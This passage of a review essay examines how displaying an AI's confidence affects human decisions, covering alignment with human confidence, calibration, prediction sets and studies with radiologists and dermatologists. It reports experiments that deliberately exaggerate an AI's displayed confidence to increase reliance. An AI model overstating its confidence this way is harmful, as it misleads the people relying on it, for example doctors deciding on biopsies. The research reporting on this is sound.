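Comparing the towards group with the recalibrated group avoids most of these problems. Both groups saw the same cards from the same kinds of pile, and players made their first guesses before seeing the AI's confidence. Wrong first guesses should therefore have occurred in similar rounds. The AI differed between the groups, and the effect was far smaller than in the other comparison.

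If alignment had caused the large differences in θ₀, recalibration should have produced a large difference too, because it closed 80% of the gap in MAE between the towards group and the away group, and 73% of the gap in EAE. But it produced only 0.02 of the 0.16 improvement, about an eighth. An improvement proportional to the reduction in alignment error would have been about 0.12. The estimate of 0.02 has a standard error of 0.03, so chance is unlikely to explain the shortfall.

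The benefit might not be proportional to the improvement in alignment. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger effect if finer bins or more calibration data reduce the alignment error further, and perhaps most of the benefit comes only when alignment is nearly perfect. But the away group was only slightly better aligned by MAE than the recalibrated group (0.10 against 0.12). The differences in what the players knew explain the results more easily.

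Even the small improvement may not be due to alignment, since recalibration also makes an AI more accurate. Corvelo Benz and colleagues point out in their description of the data that the displayed confidence depends on the player's own confidence only in the recalibrated group.

The piles with 43 and 27 reds show how this improves the AI's predictions. The original AI's confidence in red is 54% for both, and always betting on red wins 54% of the time. In the towards group, players typically see 8 reds from the first pile and have low confidence in red, but see 14 from the second and have high confidence. An ideally recalibrated AI would therefore display 66% to the player with low confidence and 42% to the one with high confidence. Betting on the colour it favours would then win 62% of the time. The real AI had only five bins at each level of human confidence, and pooling nearby values in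 a bin would weaken this correction.

We therefore can't tell from the matching rates whether players gained because the two confidences became easier to combine or because one of them became a better guide. Better calibration probably doesn't explain the gain, since the ECE fell only from 0.036 to 0.033.

The distinction may not matter much to a hospital that only wants better decisions, since recalibration made this AI slightly more useful either way. It does matter to developers who have to choose what to aim for. If the benefit comes from better predictions, they could get it from any method that makes the classifier more accurate, without asking doctors to state their confidence before every decision.

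### A control arm

Another group of players could separate the two explanations. They would see the same cards as the towards group, with an AI that was as accurate as the recalibrated one but no better aligned with them. In some rounds, chosen at random, this AI would show the exact share of red cards in the pile, and in the rest it would show its usual confidence. The researchers would include just enough exact rounds that always following this AI won as often as always following the recalibrated one. This AI would still be calibrated. The alignment violations would remain in the rounds with the usual confidence, and the researchers would need to check that the measured errors stayed close to those of the towards group.

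If the control group improved as much as the recalibrated group, better predictions would be enough to explain the gain. If the recalibrated group did better, alignment would have contributed something beyond better predictions. That result would be especially convincing because the control group would have more information. The exact shares tell players something new about the pile, whereas recalibration only rearranges the information already in the player's confidence and the AI's. Guo and colleagues' measure of the value that advice adds to a person's own judgment would quantify the control group's information advantage.

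If the control group did better, the result would be harder to interpret, because the new information could be the reason. A second control group could help by using a version of the recalibrated AI that was made less accurate, until following it won no more often than following the original AI. To reduce its accuracy, the researchers could sometimes swap its output for the output from another round with the same level of human confidence, then adjust the displayed numbers to keep them calibrated within each level. The AI would stay aligned as long as red cards were more common overall at higher levels of human confidence. If players still did better with this AI than with the original, its accuracy could not be the reason.

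Either comparison would need many more players. After exclusions, the towards group had 85 people and the recalibrated group had 91, which gave a standard error for θ₀ of 0.03, larger than the effect. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about nine times as many people, or roughly 800 per group. Researchers could need fewer if they dropped the most lopsided piles, where almost everyone guesses right the first time, and used more of the piles in which the original and recalibrated AIs favour different colours.

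## Experiments that changed the stated confidence in other ways

Other researchers have changed the confidence an AI displays without trying to align it with human confidence. Most of these changes rescale the numbers but keep their order, so they barely affect alignment. If people's decisions still get better or worse, something other than alignment must be responsible.

### Exaggerated confidence

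Before testing uncalibrated advice, Vodrahalli and colleagues modelled how people respond to an adviser. They used 7,871 answers from 246 Americans who had done the art, cities, sarcasm and census tasks. The "AI" was again an average of earlier participants' answers. About half the time, people did not change their answer after seeing the advice, so the researchers modelled the response in two steps. One small neural network predicted whether a person would move the slider at all, and another predicted how far. Both networks used the person's initial confidence, the AI's confidence, whether the two agreed, and personal details such as age and opinion of AI.

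In the fitted model, people moved furthest when the advice was confident and contradicted them. When the advice agreed with them, they moved most if they had been unsure and the AI was confident.

The researchers then searched for the display of confidence that would produce the best final answers from these simulated people. If c is the AI's confidence in the answer it favours, which is at least 50%, the display showed

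displayed confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(αA + β)), where A = ln(c / (1 − c)).

Here α controls how steeply the displayed confidence rises with c, and β raises the minimum. Setting α to 1 and β to 0 leaves c unchanged. For example, with an α of 1 and a β of 2, 50% becomes 88%, 60% becomes 92% and 90% becomes 98.5%. The recommended answer does not change. The best β was large, so the display showed considerable confidence even in answers the AI barely favoured. Vodrahalli and colleagues concluded that people get little use from advice until its confidence passes a certain level.

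They tested the exaggerated display on new participants, 50 per task, and randomly assigned each person to see either the original or the exaggerated confidence. They left out the random shifts that had made the advice less accurate in the earlier data. The advice was right 90% of the time in Art, 87% in Cities and 78% in the other two tasks. People gained more from the exaggerated advice in nearly every task, and most in Art and Cities.

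The team repeated the Art and Cities experiments in the UK, again with 50 people per task. Final accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher with the exaggerated display in Art and 1.7 points higher in Cities. The difference in Cities could easily be chance, since only about 25 people saw each version. When the US and UK data were combined, the improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

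In a smaller follow-up, 100 people did the Art task. Some of them saw the same confidence, either moderate or very high, with every piece of advice.

| Displayed confidence | People | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25 | 69.0% | 79.2% |
| Exaggerated | 28 | 69.9% | 82.7% |
| Always moderate | 23 | 63.2% | 79.8% |
| Always very high | 24 | 70.3% | 81.5% |

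People who saw a constant confidence figure learned only which answer the AI favoured, yet they improved at least as much as those who saw the original confidence. The groups were small, and the "always moderate" group had the most room to improve because it started lowest. But when the researchers made the groups more comparable by averaging the gains over equal ranges of initial confidence, the gain with each of the three altered displays was still at least 7.5 points larger than with the original. In this task, people benefited more from being encouraged to follow good advice than from information about when to doubt it.

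The exaggerated display can't have worked by improving alignment, because it keeps the AI's confidence values in the same order. It also doesn't change the best decisions that the two confidences allow. People got closer to those decisions. This fits the earlier explanation that, in the recorded decisions from the same four tasks, people fell short of a good adviser because they gave their own answers too much weight.

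### When exaggeration helps and when it harms

In a task with two possible answers, the effect on accuracy depends on the cases in which exaggeration makes people switch to the AI's answer. If these make up a share s of all cases, and the AI is right in a share q of them, then

change in accuracy = s × (2q − 1).

If exaggerating the AI's confidence makes people switch to its answer in an extra 10% of cases, accuracy rises by four percentage points when the AI is right in 70% of those cases and falls by two when it is right in only 40%.

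When an AI is more accurate than a person, it is right in more than half of their disagreements. In Art, people alone were right 64% of the time and the advice was right 90% of the time. If people's mistakes were independent of the AI's, the advice would be right in about 84% of disagreements. In Census, where people were right 70% of the time and the advice 78%, the figure would be 60%, so people had less to gain from being pushed toward the advice.

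These averages make exaggerating the AI's confidence look somewhat better than it is. The display raises low confidence the most, so the extra switches come disproportionately from cases in which the AI is most often wrong. Someone who would sensibly have ignored advice given with 55% confidence may follow it when the screen shows 90%.

Exaggeration can also harm a person who is better than she thinks. Vodrahalli and colleagues consider a theoretical case in which people follow whichever confidence is higher, their own or the AI's. Suppose an expert says she is 80% confident in answers that are right 96% of the time. An AI that shows 85% would lead her to abandon better answers, so it should show less than its true confidence. In the same model, an AI should exaggerate its confidence if people follow it only when it is ten points more confident than they are.

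Even with an excellent AI, the formula can cause problems when one mistake is more harmful than the other. For example, suppose a nodule has a 40% chance of cancer and a doctor should order a biopsy when the chance is above 20%. The software predicts "benign" with 60% confidence, but with the α of 1 and β of 2 used above, it would display 92%. The doctor would read this as an 8% chance of cancer and wait. The formula pushes confidence away from 50%, which is the right dividing line only when both mistakes are equally bad. Vodrahalli and colleagues note that developers could adjust the display for unequal harms. They also say that their method can mislead users and isn't currently suitable for practical use.

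In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) asked 135 Mechanical Turk workers to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories with help from one of three classifiers. Some saw only the classifier's top answer, and others saw a colour-coded display of its confidence in every category. The confidence display raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% when the classifier was better than people, but lowered them by 23% when it was worse. For someone who would otherwise be right 80% of the time, that means a rise to 82% or a fall to about 75%.

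The display also made people switch answers more often with the worst classifier and less often with the best one. The opposite would have helped them if they had treated each classifier as either good or bad overall. The worst classifier was also the worst calibrated, and Tejeda Lemus and colleagues say they can't separate the two causes. They also didn't measure whether its confidence was aligned with people's.

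### Correcting for how people perceive probabilities

Exaggeration also has a justification in prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. According to the theory, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, describe the perceived probability with a standard formula:

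w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

They set γ to 0.71, an estimate from a survey of Americans. With this value, a stated 90% feels like 79% and a stated 10% feels like 17%. The researchers therefore adjusted calibrated probabilities in the opposite direction, so that people would perceive the correct figure. Their formula is approximate and overcorrects high probabilities: it turns 90% into 99.8%, while an exact correction would give about 97%.

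They tested the adjustment on Mechanical Turk in two tasks. In one, 150 people read 20 rain forecasts and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people played loan officers. They read about a borrower and rated how likely they were to approve the loan, then saw the model's probability of repayment and could revise their rating. In both tasks, participants saw the outcome after each case. Different groups saw the model's raw probabilities, calibrated probabilities, or an adjusted version of either. A control group saw adjusted figures paired with random outcomes.

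Calibration alone cut the model's expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans, but people's ratings followed the calibrated probabilities about as closely as the raw ones. Ratings followed probabilities that were both calibrated and adjusted more closely than those in any other group. This difference was significant in every comparison except the one with adjusted raw probabilities for loans. People said they trusted the model about equally whichever probabilities they saw, unless the outcomes were random.

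In their 2026 conference abstract, Nizri and colleagues conclude that their approach adds value whether people depend entirely on the model or use it as a second opinion. But they measured the correlation between people's ratings and the model's predictions, which is a form of agreement with the AI, and not whether people cancelled the right picnics or approved the right loans. Spreading the displayed figures further apart can also raise the correlation by itself, because the same amount of carelessness in the ratings then lowers it less. The control group doesn't rule this out, because people who watched the forecasts fail had good reason to stop following them.

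The null result for calibration may not support the 2023 argument that calibration isn't enough. It fits that argument in one respect, because the researchers used a calibration method that never reverses the order of two probabilities, so they changed the model's calibration but barely changed its alignment. But the result was much the same for rain, where participants had no information of their own about the day's weather and so no separate confidence for the model to align with. Perhaps people don't react much to a change of eight or nine points.

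### Confidence in the wrong order

A calibration experiment with a much larger effect appears to contradict both of these studies. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. The experiment used the two-stage protocol, and the advice came from a simulated AI that labelled its confidence high, medium or low. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on half of the puzzles, whereas participants in an earlier pilot had been right only 26% of the time.

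Advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the stated confidence was "calibrated" and by two points when it was "miscalibrated". Miscalibration also made both kinds of reliance error more common. The odds ratio for giving up a right answer for wrong advice, rather than keeping it, rose from 0.14 to 0.46, and the ratio for rejecting right advice, rather than accepting it, rose from 0.54 to 6.29.

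Fregosi and colleagues apply the word "calibrated" to single answers. They count an answer as calibrated if it is right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and as miscalibrated if it is wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier would give some "miscalibrated" answers by this definition, because about 20 of every 100 answers it gives with 80% confidence would be wrong.

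With that definition, people who follow confident advice and ignore hesitant advice will do well on the calibrated puzzles and badly on the others. The experiment shows that people do behave this way, which supports the assumption of monotone policies. It doesn't show that reducing a real classifier's calibration error would raise accuracy by anything like 18 points. A developer can't select only the calibrated answers without knowing in advance which answers are wrong.

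The size of the gap is also uncertain because everyone solved the same puzzles in the same order, and the two categories contained different puzzles. The calibrated puzzles may have differed from the others in difficulty or in how tempting the wrong answers were.

Fregosi and colleagues present their results as a warning against the deliberate exaggeration that Vodrahalli and colleagues tested, but the two manipulations are very different. The exaggerated display still showed higher confidence for the AI's more reliable answers than for its less reliable ones. On Fregosi and colleagues' miscalibrated puzzles, the AI showed high confidence in wrong answers and low confidence in right ones. To do well on those puzzles, people would have had to accept low-confidence advice and reject high-confidence advice. *Learning to Trust* (2026) examines whether people can learn to do this when an AI's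 confidence is consistently reversed. Fregosi and colleagues' participants had no chance to learn it, because the miscalibrated puzzles were mixed with others on which the usual reading of confidence was correct.

### Confidence that drifts

All these experiments treat a person's own confidence as formed before the advice and independent of it. That holds for a single case, but not over a long session. Li and colleagues had participants make 40 income predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its confidence averaged 80.4%.

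Although participants reported their own confidence before seeing the AI's on each question, the gap between their average confidence and the AI's shrank by 0.42 standard deviations once the AI was present. After the AI was removed, the gap was still 0.30 standard deviations smaller than at the start. It shrank whether the AI advised the participants, shared the decision with them or decided by itself while they watched. The effect was weaker when participants learned after each question whether they had been right, and in that group the change was no longer significant after the AI was removed.

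Participants' confidence changed, but their accuracy stayed at about 64%. While working with the AI, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards its confidence level made their calibration worse. At the start, more confident participants were slightly more accurate (a correlation of 0.17), but the researchers found no significant relationship after introducing the AI.

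Among participants who received advice, those with worse calibration more often rejected correct advice and made less accurate final decisions. These correlations were modest (0.34 and −0.22) and don't prove that worse calibration caused the mistakes.

The experiment had no group that worked without an AI throughout, and it did not test an AI with a different average confidence. Some of the change could come from practice or from getting used to the slider. Li and colleagues point out that participants who started more confident than the AI tended to become less confident, which is evidence against a general rise in confidence. An AI with an average confidence of 60% would be a better test, because it should lower most people's confidence.

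Li and colleagues measured people's confidence in their own answers, but h changes with that confidence. If a doctor becomes more certain of all her answers, her values of h spread out towards 0% and 100%.

This causes errors in software that the developer has recalibrated within fixed levels of h. Suppose the tool counts any h above 75% as "high". When the developer collected the data, 80% of the "high" nodules with a given software score were malignant. Among nodules with the same score that the doctor rated between 65% and 75%, 60% were malignant. After some months with the software, her confidence in worrying nodules has risen by ten points, so she enters both groups as "high". If the groups are equally common, 70% of the "high" nodules with that score are now malignant, but the tool still shows 80%.

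Her ranking of the nodules may not have changed. If she has only stretched her scale, the original software is as well aligned with her as before, and only the recalibrated version has gone wrong. When a hospital pools data from several doctors, drift can also damage alignment, because some doctors will change more than others and the same h will no longer mean the same thing across the group.

New calibration data would correct the bins for a while, but the new bins would also change the confidence on the screen, which may shift the doctor's confidence again. A hospital would do better to collect its data from doctors who already use the software, and to check regularly whether each level of h still has the same share of cancers. Prompt feedback should also help. Players in the card game saw the card after every round, so drift was probably a smaller problem there than it would be in a clinic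 that waits months for a diagnosis.

Deliberately exaggerating an AI's confidence could also become less effective as users' own confidence drifts. An AI that always appears very sure may gradually make its users surer of themselves, and confident people follow advice less. Vodrahalli and colleagues assumed that people's behaviour stayed the same during their experiment and suggested that future work study how it changes over time.

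### Narrowing the options

Gomez Rodriguez has also helped to develop systems that require people to choose from a prediction set instead of interpreting a confidence value. A prediction set is a list of options that contains the right answer with a probability chosen in advance. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested this with 2,751 online participants who sorted photographs into 16 categories. Alone, people were right 76.0% of the time and the classifier 84.8%. Participants who had to choose from the list did better than those who could also choose something else, across all the competitive settings for the length of the list. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, found in a randomised trial that lists that grow when the model is less certain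 help people more than lists that always have three options. In a firefighting game with 1,600 players, which Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) describe in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, people with a restricted choice of moves achieved complementarity, scoring about 30% better than people alone and 2% better than the AI alone. However, a list without the right answer forces a mistake on someone who might have been right unaided, a harm that Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) try to limit in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*. Prediction sets also help little when there are only two options, such as doing a biopsy or waiting, because the list either contains one option and makes the decision for the doctor, or contains both and shows only that the software is uncertain.

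### What alignment explains

Alignment best explains the poor results on the miscalibrated puzzles. People treated higher confidence as a stronger reason to follow the AI, even where higher confidence meant the AI was right less often. But this fault could have been found by checking how often the AI was right at each level of confidence, without measuring the participants' own confidence, h. The 2023 argument concerns a fault that can be seen only by looking at both confidences together, and none of these experiments created that fault on purpose.

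The gains from exaggerated and constant confidence need a different explanation, because neither display was better at ranking the AI's answers by how likely they were to be right. A good explanation is how much weight people give to advice and whether the adviser deserves more. Prediction sets instead help by removing some wrong answers, so people can benefit without judging how far to trust the AI.

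These results are consistent with the theorems, which concern the best decisions that two confidences allow. But they mean that changing the display can raise accuracy by several points while alignment stays fixed. An experiment on alignment therefore needs versions of the AI that are equally persuasive as well as equally accurate. Recalibration within levels of h can easily make one version more persuasive, because it often moves the displayed values closer to 0% or 100%. In the four-cell example, it replaced displays of 40% and 60% with values from 10% to 80%, and a doctor might follow the new values more readily just because they look more decisive.

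## Medical professionals shown an AI's confidence

Unlike most lay participants, doctors often know something that the AI advising them doesn't. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured how much this extra knowledge helps radiologists and how well they combine what they know with an AI's probabilities. They recruited 227 radiologists, which they say is more than in earlier work.

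### Chest X-rays with and without help

The radiologists read chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford's healthcare system. Most worked for companies that read images remotely for American hospitals, and 33 worked for a hospital group in Vietnam. For each patient, they used a slider to give the probability of each possible finding and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and the space around it.

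The radiologists assessed patients under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the X-ray and an AI's probabilities, with the X-ray and the patient's history, or with all three. The probabilities came from CheXpert, a neural network trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which CheXpert uses. This information can clarify an ambiguous X-ray. For example, a cloudy area in a patient with a persistent cough is probably pus from pneumonia, but without the cough, cancer becomes more likely.

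Agarwal and colleagues used three designs. In one, 159 radiologists saw each patient only once, with 15 patients in each condition. In another, the 33 Vietnamese radiologists assessed the same 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart. In the third, 35 radiologists assessed 50 patients without the AI and then again with it.

Only the design with 35 radiologists has the usual problem that a second look might change an answer by itself. The other two randomized the order of the conditions, so practice and repetition affected readings with and without the AI about equally. Memory doesn't seem to have mattered much either. The Vietnamese radiologists moved towards the AI's prediction when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it in an earlier session.

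Most of these conditions have no definitive test, and doctors usually order further tests only for patients they already suspect of having the condition. The researchers therefore asked five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai, a hospital in New York, to assess every patient from the X-ray and the history. The researchers counted a finding as present if the average probability the panel gave it was above 50%. "Accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with that panel.

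### Average effects

Measured against the panel, CheXpert had an area under the ROC curve of 0.85 and ranked patients better than 78% of the radiologists did. A simple statistical combination of the radiologists' and CheXpert's probabilities reached 0.88, so using both could improve on CheXpert alone.

The researchers measured how far each answer was from the panel's verdict. If a radiologist gave an 80% probability to a finding that the panel considered present, the distance was 0.2. When radiologists saw only the X-ray, the average distance was 0.226. The table shows how each kind of help changed that average, with standard errors in brackets. A negative number means the radiologists moved closer to the panel's verdict.

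| Help | Distance from the AI | Distance from the panel |
|---|---|---|
| AI probabilities | −0.040 (0.003) | +0.003 (0.004) |
| Patient history | −0.001 (0.002) | −0.009 (0.004) |
| Additional effect of having both | +0.002 (0.003) | +0.001 (0.005) |

When the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, they closed almost a fifth of the gap between those and their own. Seeing the probabilities didn't bring them closer to the panel on average, and it made them about 4% slower. Seeing the patient's history reduced their distance from the panel by 4%.

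The finding about history is less certain than it appears because the panel had also read the history. Radiologists who saw it would tend to agree with the panel more, even where the history was misleading. The benefit of history disappeared when radiologists were instead compared with the average answer of other participants who had seen only the X-ray. The benefit was also too small to distinguish from zero in an analysis of only the patients on whom the panel was not closely divided, and in another that corrected for radiologists who used the probability scale badly.

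The finding about the AI depends less on the choice of standard. Agarwal and colleagues tried several others, and the AI's average benefit never exceeded 0.006. But the AI's lead over the radiologists depends heavily on the standard. Judged against the other participants' average answers, CheXpert did better than only 43% to 48% of the radiologists, depending on whether those participants had seen the history. If CheXpert is about as good as a typical radiologist, simply moving towards its answers would probably not help much, although combining them well with the radiologist's own still should.

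The average also combines effects in opposite directions. Radiologists' assessments moved closer to the panel's when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and further away when the AI gave a mid-range probability. In the two designs with repeated readings, the AI appeared to improve the assessments of radiologists who had been uncertain without it and worsen those of radiologists who had been confident that nothing was wrong.

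The differences in this split by the radiologist's own answer could partly come from radiologists' answers varying between two readings of the same image. Suppose a radiologist's probability for a healthy patient varies from day to day between 5% and 25%. If the researchers select the readings near 5%, the other reading of the same patient will usually be higher, and so worse, with or without the AI. For the same reason, unusually high readings of healthy patients will tend to improve. The split by the AI's probability avoids this problem because CheXpert gives the same number every time.

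### Two errors in combining the evidence

More information can't harm someone who uses it correctly, so the radiologists must have made mistakes when they combined the AI's evidence with their own. Agarwal and colleagues identify two of these mistakes. An example with invented numbers shows how each one happens.

Suppose 20% of patients have a condition, which is odds of 1 to 4. The software gives one patient a 33% chance, or odds of 1 to 2, so its evidence has doubled the odds. A radiologist who noticed a faint shadow on the same X-ray thinks the chance is 50%, or even odds. If her evidence and the software's were independent, she should double her odds too, to 2 to 1, or 67%.

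But the software analysed the same shadow, so her estimate already reflects some of the same evidence. To adjust it correctly, she would need to know what the software usually outputs for patients she rates at 50%. Suppose that 100 of 200 such patients have the condition, and that the software gives 33% to 20 of those who have it and 40 of those who don't. Then 20 of the 60 patients with this output have the condition. She should lower her estimate to 33%, because 33% is a low score for a patient with a visible shadow.

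A radiologist who raises her estimate to 67% is treating the AI's prediction as independent of her own evidence. This is the correlation neglect discussed earlier with the card game. Agarwal and colleagues call their more general version signal dependence neglect.

They call the other error automation neglect, which means giving the AI's evidence too little weight compared with one's own. They measured it with this model:

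log(final odds) = d × log(own odds) + b × log(factor from the AI)

The factor is the number by which the AI's output multiplies the odds. It was 2 for the radiologist who assumed independence. Someone who reasons perfectly has a b and a d of 1 and uses the correct factor, which was 1/2 in the example. The researchers estimated that the radiologists had a d of 0.88 and a b of only 0.26. The model also fitted best when they calculated the factor as if the AI's evidence were independent of the radiologist's.

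With a b of 0.26, a factor of 2 shrinks to about 1.2, and the radiologist in the example ends at 54% instead of 67%. The low weight helps her here because she is moving in the wrong direction, but it hurts her when the AI has good evidence. If the software gave 5%, the factor would be about 0.21, and with independent evidence she should fall from 50% to 17%. With a b of 0.26, she would fall only to 40%.

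The researchers used their data to estimate how the AI's prediction should have changed each radiologist's answer. They then compared that change with the one that would follow from treating the AI's prediction as independent of the radiologist's own judgment.

| Change from treating the AI as independent | Share of readings | Actual effect of the AI | Effect if combined correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
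| Right direction and not too large | 25% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Right direction but too large | 52% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Wrong direction | 22% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The two effect columns again show the change in distance from the panel. Radiologists benefited from the AI in the quarter of readings where assuming independence did no harm, and lost about as much in the rest, so the actual effect, weighted by row size, is close to zero. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would have moved about 0.077 closer to the panel, a third of the original distance.

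The finding that radiologists gave the AI little weight depends on taking their probabilities at face value. When the researchers corrected those probabilities for poor calibration before fitting the model, b rose to 0.60 and d fell to 0.64, so by this estimate the radiologists gave the AI's evidence almost the same weight as their own. The corrected version fitted the data much worse, but its results still favoured the assumption of independence over the alternatives, so the evidence for that error is stronger than the evidence for the low weight.

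A lack of effort or understanding probably doesn't explain the results. Before starting, participants saw 50 example X-rays with the AI's output and had to correctly answer questions about the task, including one about what a probability of 80% means. About 60% had used AI tools for radiology before. Offering some participants a $120 bonus that depended on accuracy made no significant difference.

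Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals should usually let either the AI or an unassisted radiologist decide, depending on the AI's prediction. In their calculations for airspace opacity, radiologists would handle about half of the cases if a missed finding is considered very harmful, mostly without seeing the AI's output. Nalisnick and colleagues, by contrast, prefer combining predictions to delegating cases when a person has information that the software lacks. Their argument applies to combining predictions with a formula, and much of the benefit can disappear when people combine them in their heads, as the radiologists did.

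### Differences between radiologists

A companion analysis in the journal *Nature Medicine* tested whether anything predicts which radiologists benefit from the AI, since a hospital might hope to give it only to them. The sample was 140 radiologists from the two designs with randomly ordered conditions (Rajpurkar, 2024, *Reporting Summary*). Of the 136 who answered a survey, 35 specialised in chest radiology and 73 had used AI tools before. Their experience ranged from 1 to 45 years.

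Agarwal and colleagues report that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted how much a radiologist gained from the AI. They also cite a 2026 reanalysis by Daniel Martin, in which radiologists with more realistic beliefs about their own accuracy gained more. That would make sense, since people need to know how good their own judgment is to decide when to replace it with the AI's.

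In the full experiment, 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI than without it. Chance alone would produce a split close to half and half if the AI made no difference to anyone, so this figure doesn't show that the AI helps some radiologists and not others. The estimates of b and d for individual radiologists are better evidence of such a difference, because they varied from person to person even after a correction for sampling error.

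### Alignment in the radiology data

The experiment recorded everything needed to measure alignment. In each of about 21,000 assessments made without the AI, the radiologist gave a probability, which can be matched with CheXpert's probability for the same patient and the panel's verdict. Rajpurkar says researchers can request the dataset used in the companion analysis, so they could calculate the MAE and the EAE for professionals with a real classifier.

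The number of separate outcomes is smaller but still useful. Assessing 324 patients for two findings gives 648 outcomes, compared with about 32 in each of the four tasks that Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez analysed in 2023. The panel considered the finding present in about 95 of the 648. CheXpert rarely gave a probability above 80%, so the cells with the highest AI confidence would contain few patients, and a violation measured there could easily be due to chance.

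Agarwal and colleagues published a result that bears on alignment. They divided CheXpert's probabilities into five ranges, and within every range the radiologists gave higher probabilities on average to findings that were present than to findings that were absent. In the misleading four-cell example from earlier, the pattern is reversed among the nodules that the software rates at 60%, and the doctor worries more often about the benign ones than the malignant ones. The radiology data show no such reversal in the average for any range, but smaller reversals could still be present within a range or for individual radiologists.

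The panel may also hide violations. Suppose radiologists tend to mistake a certain kind of harmless scar for disease. The participants would give these patients a high probability of disease, and the panel might well make the same mistake and record the disease as present. High human confidence would then appear alongside a high frequency of disease in the data, although the patients were healthy. The 2023 argument is largely about patterns like this one. Only an outcome that doesn't depend on other radiologists' opinions, such as a biopsy, would reliably reveal them.

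Agarwal and colleagues in effect assumed alignment, without testing for it, when they calculated the correct way to combine the evidence. They used a machine-learning model and required that its estimate never fall when the radiologist's probability or the AI's rose. If the true frequencies violate this condition, the best possible combination would be better than they estimated.

The assumption does, however, let us rule out misalignment as the reason radiologists missed most of the benefit. Because the model's estimates never fall when either confidence rises, a radiologist who acted on them would be following a monotone policy. That policy would have been a good one, since the model's estimates for patients not used in training were much closer to the panel's than the assisted radiologists' were. The model did have an advantage, because it also used the probabilities for the patient's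 other possible findings and the identity of the radiologist who gave each answer. But the simple combination that ranked patients better than CheXpert did not need this information.

The radiologists' behaviour also fits the 2023 assumption. Because b and d are above zero, their final probability rises with both their own confidence and the AI's. On average, then, they followed a monotone rule, but with the wrong weights. Better alignment would not by itself correct those weights, though it might make the mistakes less serious.

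How much harm a violation would do also depends on the radiologist. The researchers estimated from the recommendations for treatment or follow-up that the median radiologist considered a false alarm about half as bad as a missed finding, which implies acting when the probability exceeds about 33%. This threshold ranged from about 21% to 56% for the middle half of the radiologists, so the same violation could harm some radiologists' decisions and not others'.

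### Dermatologists advised by a calibrated network

Vodrahalli and colleagues, who created the Human-AI Interactions dataset, also ran their experiment with 37 practising dermatologists, 23 of them in the United States. They asked the dermatologists whether they would biopsy a skin lesion shown in a photograph. The advice came from a neural network they had trained on images of skin lesions. The network was well calibrated on the images in the experiment, with an ECE of 0.068. As in the lay tasks, half of the participants read that the advice came from an AI, and the other half read that it came from people.

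| Label on the advice | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Accuracy of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 67.6% | 74.0% | 83.3% |
| Human | 67.9% | 74.2% | 83.3% |

The dermatologists closed about two fifths of the gap between themselves and the network. They used the advice in about 30% of cases, less often than lay participants did in any of the four tasks. The odds of using it fell by roughly 57% with each additional standard deviation of experience (about nine years), although this estimate is imprecise because it comes from 37 people.

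In other respects the dermatologists responded much like the lay participants. Their odds of using the advice fell by about 41% for each standard deviation increase in their own confidence and rose by about 30% for each standard deviation increase in the network's.

With calibrated advice, the dermatologists scored nine points lower than they would have by always agreeing with it. As in the lay tasks, poor alignment can't explain this shortfall, and the dermatologists probably gave their own opinion too much weight. They may also have improved a little by looking again, but this effect can't be separated from that of the advice because everyone received advice before answering the second time.

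Accuracy is an awkward measure here because even a sensible biopsy counts as a mistake if the lesion was benign. The slider also ran from definitely doing a biopsy to definitely not doing one, so its position reflects both how likely the dermatologist thought cancer was and how cautious she was. The position would still work as a measure of human confidence for alignment, as long as each dermatologist's caution stayed the same from case to case.

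### High and low confidence in breast ultrasound

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, studied how clinicians respond to different levels of displayed AI confidence. Their 28 participants, most of them radiologists, classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant in five rounds of ten images, in a fixed order. The first round had no AI, the second showed the AI's diagnosis, and the later rounds also showed its probability for each of the three options. The AI was right about 81% of the time.

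The researchers sorted the images afterwards by whether the AI's highest probability was at least 90%, rather than varying the displayed confidence. They compared both sets with the images from the round that showed only a diagnosis. When the AI was less than 90% confident, clinicians trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer than when they saw only a diagnosis. High confidence had no significant effect on any of these measures.

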